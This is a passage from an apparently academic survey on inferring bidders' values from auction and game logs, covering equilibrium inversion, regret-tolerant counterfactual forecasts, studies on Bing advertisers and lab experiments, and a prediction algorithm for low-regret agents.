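Raising the bid by a small amount costs that amount whenever the bidder would have won anyway, which happens with probability G(b)ᴺ⁻¹. It also wins some extra auctions, each worth v − b, at a rate of (N − 1) · G(b)ᴺ⁻² · g(b). At the best bid the cost equals the gain, and rearranging gives

v = b + G(b) / [(N − 1) · g(b)].

The value is the bid plus a markup that the analyst can compute from the log. The markup is small where many rival bids lie close together, because shading there would lose many auctions.

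If three bidders have values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids two thirds of their value in equilibrium. When both rivals do this, a bid of b beats them with probability (3b/2)², and a bidder with value v maximizes expected profit, (v − b)(3b/2)², by bidding b = 2v/3. The bids then spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, so G(b) is 3b/2 and g(b) is 3/2. The markup is b/2, so a bid of 0.4 implies a value of 0.6.

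The analyst can estimate the markup from the logged bids without knowing beforehand that the values are evenly distributed. If 60% of the bids are at or below 0.4 and 15% lie between 0.35 and 0.45, the density at 0.4 is about 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, and the markup is 0.6/(2 × 1.5) = 0.2. Guerre and colleagues proved that the bids and the number of bidders are enough to recover the whole distribution of values, whatever its shape. According to Caltech's *Lecture notes* on the method, the winning bids alone are enough. The highest of three bids is at or below 0.4 only if all three are, so if 21.6% of winning bids are that low, the share of all bids that low, G(0.4), is the cube root of 0.216, which is 0.6.

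Now suppose the seller announces a reserve price of 0.5. The bidder who bid 0.4 has a value of 0.6, so buying at 0.5 is still profitable, and the equilibrium formula in the Caltech notes gives a new bid of 0.516. A replay of the log would instead treat the old bid of 0.4 as lost. A bidder with a value of 0.9, whose old bid of 0.6 already cleared the reserve, raises its bid to 0.651 because the remaining rivals bid more. Average revenue rises from 0.5 to 0.531, although one auction in eight ends without a sale.

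No other reserve would earn more here if the seller has no use for the item. *Empirical Perspectives on Auctions* (Hortaçsu and Perrigne, 2021) gives the general rule that the best reserve r satisfies r = v₀ + (1 − F(r))/f(r), where v₀ is what the item is worth to the seller, F(r) is the share of bidders with values below r, and f(r) is the density of values at r. To use this rule, a seller needs the distribution of values, which is a large part of why economists estimate it.

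### What the inversion assumes

The formula gives the right values only if bidders choose their most profitable bids and have correct beliefs about their rivals. Bidders who overestimate the competition bid too much, and the analyst mistakes the excess for a higher value.

The payoff formula must also be right. In the model above, each bidder knows what winning is worth to them. In an auction for drilling rights, the oil is worth much the same to everyone, and each company has only an estimate of how much there is. The company with the highest estimate tends to win and has probably overestimated, so a careful bidder bids lower to allow for this. The Caltech notes cite a result by Laffont and Vuong that an analyst who sees only bids from auctions with the same number of bidders cannot tell this situation from one in which bidders have private but correlated values. The two situations can lead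 to different bids under new rules.

Finally, the analyst needs to know which equilibrium the bidders will reach after the change. Even a second-price auction has more than one. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and one always bids 1 while the other always bids 0. The first wins for free, and the second could win only by paying 1, so neither gains by changing its bid. The seller earns nothing, compared with an average of 0.33 if both bid their values. Analysts normally assume the truthful equilibrium, because bidding your value is a best response to anything a rival does.

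### A test with known values

In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the values and can check whether the inversion recovers them. *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortacsu, 2003) used data from an earlier experiment on 18 business students to do this. Each student received random values between $0 and $30 and submitted one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six.

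With three bidders, the students tended to bid too much. Their bids differed from the equilibrium bids by $2.55 on average, and the inversion produced many values between $30 and $40, although no true value was above $30. For example, if everyone bids five sixths of their value instead of the equilibrium two thirds, the highest bids are about $25. An analyst who assumes equilibrium multiplies those bids by 3/2 and gets a top value of about $37.50.

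With six bidders, the average difference was only $0.94, and the recovered distribution of values was not statistically distinguishable from the true one. Estimating a separate bid distribution for each student also fixed most of the problem with three bidders, but this requires many bids from each bidder, which platforms usually have.

Bajari and Hortacsu also tried models with less rational bidders. One, in which bidders knew only the bids they had seen so far, gave value estimates that were too low with three bidders and too high with six. In another, bidders made random mistakes, with more costly mistakes being rarer, much like the Boltzmann-rational agents of the previous section. This model greatly overstated the highest values with three bidders. Replacing optimal bidding with a specific theory of mistakes did not improve the estimates. The comparison covered only the estimated values,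 not forecasts for new rules.

With three bidders, the students' mistakes lost them an average of only $0.36 per auction compared with equilibrium bidding. A student with a value of $24 who bid $4 too much lost about $1 in expected profit, but the extra $4 raises the value the analyst infers by $6. A bidder can therefore earn close to the optimal profit even when the analyst's estimate of its value is badly wrong.

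### Forecasting with a tolerance for mistakes

Robust multi-agent counterfactual prediction, the method of Peysakhovich and colleagues, assumes only that each bidder's expected profit falls short of the best possible by at most ε, an amount of money. It does not require a theory of how bidders make mistakes.

For each logged bid, the analyst considers every value for which that bid was within ε of optimal under the old rules, and for each such value, every new bid within ε of optimal under the new rules, given everyone else's new bids. Many combinations of values and new bids will meet these conditions. The analyst searches for the combinations with the lowest and highest revenue, or another outcome of interest, and reports them as a pessimistic and an optimistic forecast.

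Peysakhovich and colleagues treat this as an imaginary game with one player for each logged bid. Each player reports a value and a new bid, and its loss is the larger of two regrets, one for the logged bid under the old rules and one for the new bid under the new rules. If the usual assumptions hold exactly, the game has a single equilibrium, in which every player reports the true value and the bid that the real bidder would make under the new rules. Allowing each player a loss of up to ε turns this single forecast into a range.

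The tolerance also covers small errors in the payoff formula. If the formula's profit figure for each bid is off by at most one cent, a truly optimal bid can appear at most two cents worse than the bid with the highest calculated profit.

Finding the exact ends of the range is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Peysakhovich and colleagues use an approximate search. Each simulated player looks at the others' past choices and, among the replies within ε of the best, picks the one that lowers revenue most (for the pessimistic forecast) or raises it most (for the optimistic one). They prove that if the search settles, no single player could push the forecast further while staying within ε of its best reply. But the search may not settle, and a more extreme forecast may exist that requires several players to change at once, so the true range can be wider than the one the search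 finds.

### Which forecasts survived

The auction experiment used 1,000 simulated values, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, from a first-price auction with two bidders who each bid half their value. Peysakhovich and colleagues forecast revenue in second-price auctions with various reserves and in first-price auctions with more bidders. They tried tolerances of 0.001 and 0.01, and equated the larger one with a 4% error in optimization. Allowing even that much error gave ranges far wider than the statistical error from having only 1,000 bids, so collecting more bids would not have helped much.

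The range is wide because even a small tolerance for regret allows large underbids. A bidder in a second-price auction who bids Δ below their value forgoes profit only if the rival's bid falls between their bid and their value. If rival bids are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, this happens with probability Δ and the average loss when it does is Δ/2, so the regret is Δ²/2. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows a Δ of about 0.14. If everyone underbids by that much, revenue falls by about 0.14, from an average of 0.33 without a reserve. The same tolerance under the old rules allows the inferred values to be too high or too low by a similar amount, which widens the range further. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 only reduces Δ to about 0.045, because Δ is proportional to the square root of the tolerance.

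This worst case requires everyone to overbid before the change and underbid after it. The overbidding is realistic, since the students in the laboratory did tend to overbid together. It is less obvious why the same people would then underbid, and an analyst who could rule that out would get a narrower range. But Peysakhovich and colleagues point out that real mistakes can be systematic and expensive, in which case a small tolerance is too strict.

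In the simulation from the first section, where the old reserve was 0.5, forecasts were tighter for a higher reserve than for a lower one. A standard maximum-likelihood estimate does not show this difference because it is a single number, chosen arbitrarily from values that fit the log equally well.

In the second experiment, three students each valued schools A, B and C at 5, 4 and 0. The Boston mechanism, which Boston's schools once used, gives as many students as possible their first choice, then as many of the rest as possible their second. If the other two students list A first, a student who does the same has an equal chance of getting each school, which is worth 3 on average. Listing B first instead guarantees B, which is worth 4. Some students therefore list B first although they prefer A.

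Under the Boston mechanism, an analyst who sees only the submitted lists cannot tell students who prefer A but list B first from students who really prefer B. Peysakhovich and colleagues forecast the effect of switching to random serial dictatorship, where students choose in a random order and have no reason to misreport. The switch raises truthful reporting by 26% if everyone really prefers A, but has no effect on it if the lists were already truthful. Both forecasts fit the data even if the analyst assumes that students make no mistakes. The forecast in the other direction, from serial dictatorship to Boston, was much tighter because the old lists revealed the students' true preferences.

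A third experiment tested how well reports reveal preferences, but did not forecast a rule change. Groups of 11 people choose a point between 0 and 1, and each person wants it to be close to their own ideal. If the chosen point is the mean of their reports, people exaggerate. Suppose the other ten reports average 0.5. A person whose ideal is 0.7 would have to report 2.7 to bring the mean to 0.7, so they report the maximum, 1. Anyone with an ideal above 0.55 does the same, so the analyst cannot tell their ideals apart.

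Truthful reporting is optimal if the group uses the median. It is also optimal under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which uses the mean but charges each person for the loss their report causes the others. The two rules differed greatly in how well they withstood small mistakes. Under the median rule, a false report matters only if it changes the median, so people with extreme ideals can misreport and lose almost nothing. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, any false report also changes the payment. To infer values from reports, an analyst therefore needs the old rules to have made truthful reporting optimal and misreporting substantially worse.

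A wide range of possible values can still help a seller set a price. In a study of open timber auctions described by Hortaçsu and Perrigne, Haile and Tamer (2003) assumed only that bidders never bid more than their value and never let a rival win at a price they were willing to beat. These assumptions were enough to bound the most profitable reserve price. The estimated gain in the seller's profit ranged from very little to 34%, depending on what the unsold timber was worth to the seller.

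### Several equilibria under the new rules

Suppose two advertisers are deciding whether to bid on a keyword under new rules. Each earns 3 if it is the only one to enter and loses 1 if both do. In one equilibrium, the first enters and the second stays out. In another, the second enters and the first stays out. In a third, each enters at random three quarters of the time, and one auction in sixteen has no bidder. An analyst who knew both advertisers' payoffs exactly would still not know which equilibrium to forecast.

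*Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (Kline and Tamer, 2024) starts from every set of payoffs that fits the data and computes every equilibrium outcome under the new conditions. The method also allows for influences on the players that the analyst cannot observe, and for sampling error in the estimated payoffs. It gives a range of probabilities for each outcome, such as no airline serving a particular route. It can handle changes to the payoffs, the number of players and the way they are assumed to reach equilibrium. In an application to airlines, the computation took less than an hour on consumer hardware.

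### Extrapolating without solving the new game

Sometimes the analyst can forecast without inferring values or solving for an equilibrium. If a platform has already used reserves of 1, 2 and 3 dollars in different auctions, it can forecast the effect of a 3-dollar reserve from the auctions that had one. Unlike a replay, this uses bids made in response to that reserve. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2026) proves when this forecast matches the one from solving the new game.

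Their conditions are that the change affects only something all players can observe, which rules out a change to a hidden reserve price, and that the new conditions already occur in the data. The reserve must also be unrelated to the bidders' private information, so it is a problem if the platform set high reserves when demand was strong. The analyst can sometimes correct for this by comparing auctions that were otherwise similar.

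If several equilibria are possible, the rule change must not alter how players end up in one of them. More precisely, wherever the possible equilibrium actions at a given reserve stay the same after the change, each action must remain as likely as before. Canen and Song consider this reasonable for small changes. In their simulations, the true outcome could fall outside the forecast range when this condition failed, but only slightly when the change was small.

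When some of the new conditions lie outside the data, the method gives a range. Suppose half of past auctions had a reserve of 1, 30% had 2 and 20% had 3, and the platform plans to raise every reserve by 1. If 80% of auctions with a reserve of 2 ended in a sale, and 70% of those with a reserve of 3, the first two groups contribute 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.61 to the new sale rate. No past auction had a reserve of 4, so the last group could contribute anything from 0 to 0.2, and the forecast is a sale rate between 61% and 81%.

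Canen and Song tested the approach on the 2014 repeal of a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport. Forecasts based on data from before the repeal performed well for Southwest and United. A later section covers similar tests on auctions.

The approach does not generally work if the new rules change who can take part or what actions they can choose. Canen and Song give a change of auction format as an example. A platform that has only run first-price auctions has no past second-price bids to extrapolate from. It has to infer the bidders' values first, so its forecast depends on how close to optimal the old bids were.

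## Search advertisers on Bing: inferring values from low regret

Equilibrium inversion treats every bid as a best response to the competition. This is a strong assumption for search advertising, where new campaigns start every day, rivals keep adjusting their bids and the platform runs experiments. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assumed only that an advertiser has low regret. They showed how to compute the rationalizable set, the pairs of value and regret that fit a bidder's log, and applied the method to advertisers on Bing.

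### How each alternative bid limits the value

Suppose the agent had made the same bid b′ in every round while its rivals bid as they did. Let ΔP(b′) be the resulting change in its average chance of winning, and ΔC(b′) the change in its average payment. An agent with value v would have gained v · ΔP(b′) − ΔC(b′) per round. If its regret is at most ε, no alternative can have gained it more than ε, so

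v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

The platform can compute ΔP and ΔC from the log, which leaves only v and ε unknown.

For example, suppose a rival in a first-price auction bids 2, 4, 6 and 8 in turn, and the agent always bids 5. The agent wins half the rounds and pays 2.5 a round on average. The table compares this bid with four alternatives.

| Alternative bid | Share of rounds won | Average payment | Limit on the value | With no regret | With a regret of 0.5 |
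|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | v ≥ 5 − 2ε | at least 5 | at least 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | v ≥ 7 − 4ε | at least 7 | at least 5 |
| 7 | 75% | 5.25 | v ≤ 11 + 4ε | at most 11 | at most 13 |
| 9 | 100% | 9 | v ≤ 13 + 2ε | at most 13 | at most 14 |

Always bidding 7 would have won an extra quarter of the rounds and cost an extra 2.75 a round, or 11 per extra win. An agent without regret would not have gained from that change, so its value per win is at most 11. Always bidding 3 would have given up wins in a quarter of the rounds and saved 1.75 a round, or 7 per lost win, so the value is at least 7. The other two bids do not narrow this range.

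If regret can be up to 0.5 a round, the value can be anything from 5 to 13. An agent with a value of 5 earned nothing by bidding 5, and would have earned 0.5 a round by always bidding 3.

Suppose the platform switches to a second-price auction, the agent starts bidding its value and the rival's bids stay the same. If the agent's value is between 7 and 8, it will beat the bids of 2, 4 and 6 and pay an average of 3 a round. If its value is above 8, it will win every round and pay an average of 5. So if the agent has no regret, the platform can be sure that its revenue from the agent will rise from the current 2.5 a round to between 3 and 5.

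With a regret of 0.5, the value could be as low as 5. The agent would then beat only the bids of 2 and 4, and pay 1.5 a round. The forecast now ranges from 1.5 to 5, so the platform no longer knows whether revenue will rise or fall. It can predict a rise only if it is sure the regret is below 0.25, because above that level the value could be less than 6.

### Why the rationalizable set has a simple shape

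On a graph with value on the horizontal axis and regret on the vertical axis, each alternative bid b′ gives a straight line, ε = v · ΔP(b′) − ΔC(b′). Pairs below the line are impossible, because the agent would have gained more than ε by switching to b′. The rationalizable set is therefore the region on or above every line. Lines for lower bids slope downwards, while lines for higher bids slope upwards because missing extra wins is a bigger mistake for an agent with a high value.

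The set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If two pairs satisfy the inequality for every b′, so does any weighted average of them. The values that fit a given level of regret therefore form a single interval, and the analyst only has to find its two ends. Nekipelov and colleagues note that in other games the set can have any shape.

Convexity also means that the interval widens fastest when regret is low. In the example, each extra 0.1 of regret moves each end outward by 0.4 until the regret reaches 1, and by 0.2 after that. Knowing whether an agent has almost no regret or just a little is therefore especially useful.

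### Computing the set from an auction log

Bing runs a generalized second-price auction, but ranks advertisers by their bid multiplied by a score. If an advertiser with a score of 2 ranks just above one that has a score of 1 and bids 6, it pays 3 per click, the lowest bid that keeps its position. The log contains the scores, reserve prices, click probabilities and everyone's bids, so an analyst can rerun past auctions with a different bid for one advertiser. ΔP is the resulting change in that advertiser's clicks per auction.

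Advertisers can't change their bids after every auction, so Nekipelov and colleagues treat each batch of auctions as one round and average over it. They also assume that a click is worth the same to each advertiser throughout the period.

Bids are in whole cents, so the analyst has a finite list of alternative bids to check. For each level of regret, the analyst computes the limit that each alternative places on the value, then takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no value is consistent with that level of regret, and the agent's regret must have been larger.

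Checking every cent shows that, in the example, a bid of 4.01 wins the same two rounds as a bid of 5 and saves 0.99 each time. The agent's regret is therefore at least 0.495 whatever its value, which rules out zero regret. At a regret of 0.5, the possible values shrink from 5–13 to 5.99–10.03. But the revenue forecast is still 1.5 to 5, because an agent with a value of 5.99 would lose to the rival's bid of 6.

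The limits are close together only if small changes in the bid change the number of clicks. In the search auction from the first section, an advertiser who bid 7 got 80 clicks at 2 each, while a bid above 8 would have brought 100 clicks at 8 each. The higher bid would have raised the total cost by 640, or 32 for each of the 20 extra clicks. Dropping out would have saved 2 for each of the 80 clicks. If this auction repeated unchanged, we could infer from a log with no regret only that a click is worth between 2 and 32. On Bing, the competition varies from auction to auction, so a slightly higher bid usually buys a few more clicks and the limits are tighter.

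As Hartline points out, the platform gets the rationalizable set exactly if it reruns every auction in the log. If it reruns only a sample of N auctions, the edges of the set have some error. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that this error shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3), provided that average clicks and costs do not jump when the bid changes slightly. Increasing the sample from a thousand auctions to a million reduces this bound about eightfold. The rate is faster if clicks and costs change more smoothly with the bid.

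An earlier method that assumes equilibrium has an error of about N^(−1/3) under similar conditions, so the weaker assumption requires little extra data. But a larger sample only locates the edges of the set more precisely and does not shrink it. In the example, a platform that cannot rule out a regret of 0.5 cannot tell a value of 6 from a value of 10, however much data it collects.

### Shading and learning on Bing

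Nekipelov and colleagues studied nine Bing accounts from the same industry over one week. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because these were more likely to use bidding software. Each account had many listings, typically an ad paired with a keyword, and bid separately on each. The same algorithm probably set all the bids in an account, so the listings show how one algorithm behaves in many markets.

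To summarize each listing in one number, they picked the value with the smallest relative regret, which is regret as a share of the profit from the best fixed bid. Bids averaged about 60% of this value.

About 30% of listings had a relative regret of almost zero or less. Regret can be negative because an agent that changes its bid at the right moments can do better than any fixed bid. Among the other 70%, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.4, so these listings lost about a fifth of the available profit on average. Nekipelov and colleagues conclude that bids had stabilized for some listings and that the software was still learning for the rest. The bid on one high-regret listing, for example, was rising during the week. Listings with more regret also had slightly more shading, which could mean the software was experimenting with low bids.

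The log is not enough to confirm this explanation, because a listing also shows regret if its value changed during the week. The researchers suspect this happened to the few listings whose bids seemed to exceed their value. They also had no record of the advertisers' true values, so they could not check the 40% figure.

### Picking a single value

The 40% figure depends on using relative regret. The profit from the best fixed bid grows with the value, so the same amount of regret is a smaller share of profit for an agent with a higher value. When regret is positive, minimizing relative regret therefore never gives a lower estimate of the value than minimizing regret itself, and it can give a higher one. In the example with bids in cents, regret has its minimum of 0.495 at every value from 6.01 to 10.01. The midpoint is 8.01, but relative regret is lowest at 10.01. The agent's bid of 5 is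 62% of 8.01 but only 50% of 10.01. The Bing advertisers may therefore have shaded their bids by less than 40%.

The simpler *minimum-regret estimate* is the value at the point in the rationalizable set where regret is lowest. This estimate can miss the true value, as the four-round log in the first section showed.

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, proposed an estimate that uses the whole regret curve. They assume that people tend to have low regret but do not minimize it perfectly, so values that imply more regret are less likely but still possible. The *quantal-regret estimate* is a weighted average over a grid of possible values:

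v̂ = Σ v · exp(−λ · regret(v)) / Σ exp(−λ · regret(v)).

The constant λ sets how quickly the weights fall as regret rises. The estimate is the middle of the grid if λ is 0, because all values count equally, and the minimum-regret estimate if λ is very large. As a rule of thumb, Nisan and Noti set λ to 1/Δ, where Δ is about 3% of a typical payoff. A value that implies Δ more regret than another then gets about 37% as much weight.

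The two estimates differ most when regret rises faster on one side of the minimum than on the other. Nisan and Noti illustrate this with a game in which one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Down earns the first player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up earns 0 against Right and an unknown amount x against Left. In one 200-round session, the second player chose Left 68% of the time, and the first player chose Up only 11% of the time.

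An analyst who assumes equilibrium reasons that the player used both moves, so they must have been equally good. Down would have averaged 9.32 and Up 0.68x, which gives x = 13.7. Regret is also lowest at this value, or at 13 if x must be a whole number.

If x is lower than 13, the player's mistake was to choose Up at all. Up and Left occurred together in only 7% of rounds, so lowering x by 1 adds just 0.07 to the regret. If x is higher than 13, the mistake was to choose Down so often. Down and Left occurred together in 61% of rounds, so raising x by 1 adds 0.61. A value well below 13 is therefore much more plausible than one well above it. With λ = 3, the quantal-regret estimate is 10.2, compared with a true payoff of 10.

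### The ad-auction experiment

An earlier laboratory experiment made it possible to compare these estimates with known values. It had 120 participants in 24 groups of five. The members of each group competed with one another for five advertising slots in a simulated search auction that ran once a second for 25 minutes, or 1,500 auctions. A click was worth 21 coins to one player in each group, and 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins to the other four. Players could change their bids at any time and earned real money in proportion to their final balance.

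Half the groups used the generalized second-price auction, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which bidding one's true value is optimal. Under each rule, half the groups knew their values, and the rest had to work them out from their earnings.

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, report that the players did not settle into an equilibrium. They changed their bids more and more often as the game went on, even in VCG auctions where they knew their values and only had to bid them. Their regret still fell to about 15% of the best available profit by the end. None of the 60 players in the generalized second-price auctions did better than the best fixed bid.

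Regret depended strongly on a player's value. In the second half of the game, players with a value of 45 lost less than 6% of the best available profit, while those with a value of 21 lost more than 50%. The low-value players bid too much. Nisan and Noti suggest that these players were frustrated by repeatedly getting the worst slots and kept trying to win better ones. The experimenters had assigned the values at random, so the difference in regret could not be due to differences between the players themselves.

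The researchers then hid the values and estimated them from the bids in the second half of the game. In the VCG auctions, they compared the minimum-regret estimate with the player's average bid, which should equal the value in equilibrium. The typical error (the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the true value) was 23.4% for both estimates.

For the generalized second-price auctions, minimum regret was compared with two equilibrium methods. Athey and Nekipelov's method treats a player's average bid as the best response to the range of bids the player faced. Varian's method looks for values that would make everyone's bids an equilibrium with the same prices as VCG. Only 13% of the auctions fitted this equilibrium without adjustments to the bids. The error was 25.5% for minimum regret, 28.9% for Athey and Nekipelov's method and 30.6% for Varian's. Only the difference between minimum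 regret and Varian's method was statistically significant.

So an analyst could assume less about the players without losing accuracy, but none of the methods was very accurate. They were least accurate for players who overbid. In the VCG auctions, the minimum-regret method's error was around 40% for players with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest.

### Quantal regret does better

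Nisan and Noti tested quantal regret on the same experiment, this time using all 1,500 auctions. They also used 108 sessions of two-by-two games, like the Up and Down game above, from an experiment by Selten and Chmura (2008). Each session had eight people, four in each role, who played one of 12 games for 200 rounds and switched opponents every round. Nisan and Noti hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn and estimated it from the other seven and how often people chose each move.

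The table gives the root-mean-square errors, in coins for the auctions and in payoff units for the games, where payoffs ranged from 0 to 22.

| | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Generalized second-price auctions | 9.73 (Varian), 9.87 (Athey and Nekipelov) | 8.02 | 5.09 |
| Two-by-two games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |

Quantal regret was clearly the most accurate method in all three settings. In both kinds of auction, its estimate was within 6 coins of the true value for 82% of players. In the generalized second-price auctions, minimum regret was that close for 57% of players, and the equilibrium methods for fewer than half.

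An analyst who ignored the bids and guessed 30.5 for everyone, the middle of the range from 1 to 60 that the regret methods searched, would have an error of 8.8 coins. In the generalized second-price auctions, this is better than both equilibrium methods and only slightly worse than minimum regret. The guess does well because the true values averaged 33, close to the middle of the range. Quantal regret benefits from this too, because it pulls estimates towards the middle, but its error of 5.09 shows that it also used a lot of information from the bids. A platform that knows less about the likely range of values should expect larger errors. Nisan and Noti found that estimates for the two-by-two games were still good with a wider range, especially with a larger λ.

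Minimum relative regret, the version used on the Bing data, had an error of 11.06 coins in the generalized second-price auctions, which was worse than every other method and the constant guess. This is another reason to treat the estimate of 40% shading on Bing with caution.

The two-by-two games cannot show whether minimum regret is better than equilibrium inversion, because regret in these games is always lowest at the equilibrium estimate. In the example, both methods gave 13.7. Minimum regret has a small advantage in the table because its estimates were limited to whole numbers, and rounding usually moved them toward the true value.

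Minimum regret did beat quantal regret in one version of the test. In half the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. Using this fact and combining the evidence from both players gave the analyst better information about the payoffs, which reduced the need to allow for mistakes. The error was then 1.66 for minimum regret and 1.94 for quantal regret.

Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared quantal regret with four models of how people play, using the same 108 sessions. The most accurate of the four assumes that people remember a sample of their opponents' past moves and choose the best reply to it. Its error was 2.39, which was not statistically different from quantal regret's 2.32. That model came within 3 units of the true payoff 85% of the time, compared with 81% for quantal regret, but made more large errors. All four models beat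 the equilibrium method, but they may have had an advantage because their settings were fitted to these same games with all the payoffs visible.

### People and software make different mistakes

The subjects in all these tests were people, so the results do not show how accurately the methods recover the values of software agents. The Bing accounts probably used software, but their true values are unknown. Noti and Syrgkanis tried an indirect check on Bing data, testing whether the inferred values help to predict later bids.

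Bidding software may not make some of the mistakes that people make. It does not get frustrated when it keeps landing in the worst slot, so it may not overbid for that reason. But the usual choice of λ may not suit software, because Nisan and Noti based it on the smallest difference in payoff that a person would care about.

If the platform knows which algorithm an agent runs, it may be able to prove an upper bound on the agent's regret. For the exponential-weights agent in the first section, the bound was about 0.31 after 10,000 rounds and 0.03 after a million. In the example with four alternative bids, a regret of up to 0.31 allows values from 5.8 to 12.2, so the platform still can't tell whether a second-price auction would raise its revenue. A regret of up to 0.03 allows values from 6.9 to 11.1, so the change is sure to raise revenue.

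Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023), in *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, go further and simulate the learning algorithm itself. They guess how values are distributed among advertisers, simulate the bids that learning agents with those values would make, and adjust the guess until the simulated bids match the real ones. This works even for pricing rules whose equilibrium no one has been able to calculate. They tested the method on artificial bidders with known values and also applied it to bids from a large e-commerce website. However, the artificial bidders learned in the way the method assumes, so the test does not show what happens when that assumption is wrong, and a platform usually doesn't know what software its advertisers use.

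Software can also have high regret without showing it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated competing sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a form of trial and error that keeps a running estimate of how well each price pays. The sellers ended up charging more than they would in a competitive market. When the researchers considered only costs close to a seller's true cost, its estimated regret was high. When they also allowed much higher costs, the estimate was low, because the seller's high price would have made sense for a seller with higher costs. (A later section covers sellers with several hidden costs.)

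The same thing can happen in an auction. Suppose two agents each have a value of 10, and both have come to bid 1 in a first-price auction that takes whole-dollar bids and splits ties evenly. Each earns 4.5 a round and could earn 8 by bidding 2, so each has regret of at least 3.5. If their values were between 1 and 3, the same bids would give them no regret. An analyst who looks for the values with the lowest regret will therefore conclude that they are between 1 and 3, and will forecast revenue of at most 3 a round from a second-price auction. If the agents then learned to bid their true values, revenue would be 10 a round.

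Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators find out what costs are reasonable in the industry and consider only those. A platform could do the same with values. If it knew from sales data that winning was worth at least 8 to these agents, it would calculate a regret of at least 2.5 a round and conclude that their regret was not low.

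## Google's prediction algorithm for low-regret advertisers

A log of bids is often consistent with a wide range of possible values, and picking one of them can lead to a wrong forecast. Alaei and colleagues at Google proposed an algorithm that instead keeps every set of values that fits the agent's past choices and predicts the choice that is best for the largest share of them.

### Options with changing costs

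In each round, the agent chooses one of k options, which could be advertising slots or bid levels. Option i has a cost, c_i, that can change from round to round, and both the agent and the platform see it before the agent chooses. It also has a fixed average value, v_i, between 0 and 1. The agent does not know v_i at first but learns about it from its rewards, which the platform never sees.

The best option in a round is the one with the highest profit, v_i − c_i. The agent's regret for the round is that profit minus the profit from the option it chose. Alaei and colleagues assume only that, for every T, the agent's total regret over the first T rounds is at most f(T), and that the platform knows f.

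This requirement is stricter than low regret in earlier sections, where the benchmark was the best single fixed bid. Suppose a purchase is worth 0.6 and its cost alternates between 0.4 and 0.8. Always buying and always declining both earn 0 on average, so an agent that always declines has no regret against the best fixed action. But it passes up a profit of 0.2 every other round, so its total regret in the new sense grows by 0.1 a round on average.

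If costs never changed, the platform could simply predict the option the agent had chosen most often. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that, in this case, copying the agent's previous choice loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. They also prove that no method can guarantee to recover such an agent's payoffs, because its choices may show only which option is best. When costs change, a different option may become best, and copying does not reveal which one.

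### Predicting with every value that fits

For any candidate list of values v₁, …, v_k, the platform can work out how much regret the agent would have had in each past round. The list is consistent if the running total never exceeded the limit f. At the start, every list of values between 0 and 1 is consistent. The algorithm then does the following in each round:

1. Discard the lists that the latest choice has made inconsistent.
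2. For each option, compute the share of the remaining lists for which it is best at the current costs. This share is the option's weight.
3. Predict the option with the highest weight.

Suppose the agent can either buy at the current cost or decline, which costs nothing and is worth nothing. Only the value of a purchase is unknown. The agent buys at a cost of 0.4 and declines at 0.8, so if it has no regret, the value lies between 0.4 and 0.8. At a cost of 0.5, buying is best for every value above 0.5. These values make up three quarters of the range, so the algorithm predicts a purchase with a weight of 0.75.

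If the agent's total regret can be up to 0.1, the value could be as low as 0.3, since buying at 0.4 would then have lost the agent 0.1. By the same reasoning, the value could be as high as 0.9. The weight on a purchase at 0.5 falls to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The table continues the example with an agent that declines at 0.5 twice.

| Cost | Choice | Weight on buying, no regret | Values left | Weight on buying, regret up to 0.1 | Values left |
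|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Buys | 0.60 | 0.4–1 | 0.60 | 0.3–1 |
| 0.8 | Declines | 0.33 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.29 | 0.3–0.9 |
| 0.5 | Declines | 0.75 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.67 | 0.3–0.6 |
| 0.5 | Declines | 0 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.33 | 0.3–0.55 |

The third prediction is wrong in both versions, and the agent's choice then removes at least half of the remaining range. When the agent is allowed some regret, each further refusal at 0.5 brings the upper limit closer to 0.5, because an agent with a higher value would be repeating the same mistake and would soon use up its regret allowance.

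With more options, the consistent lists form a k-dimensional shape with flat sides, and the weights are shares of its volume. Each round can add more sides, so the weights become harder to calculate as the log grows.

### Why the score is regret

Alaei and colleagues judge the algorithm by its own regret, which is how much an agent would lose by following the predictions instead of always choosing the best option. They give two reasons for not judging it by the number of correct predictions. An agent's choice between two options with the same cost and value is arbitrary. And if an option has always been too expensive, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent will choose it when it first becomes affordable.

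This score ignores revenue, which is a drawback for a platform. Suppose one slot is worth 0.9 to an advertiser and costs 0.8, while another is worth 0.2 and costs 0.1. Both bring the advertiser a profit of 0.1, so predicting the wrong slot adds no regret, even though the platform earns eight times as much from the first.

### The bound and its proof

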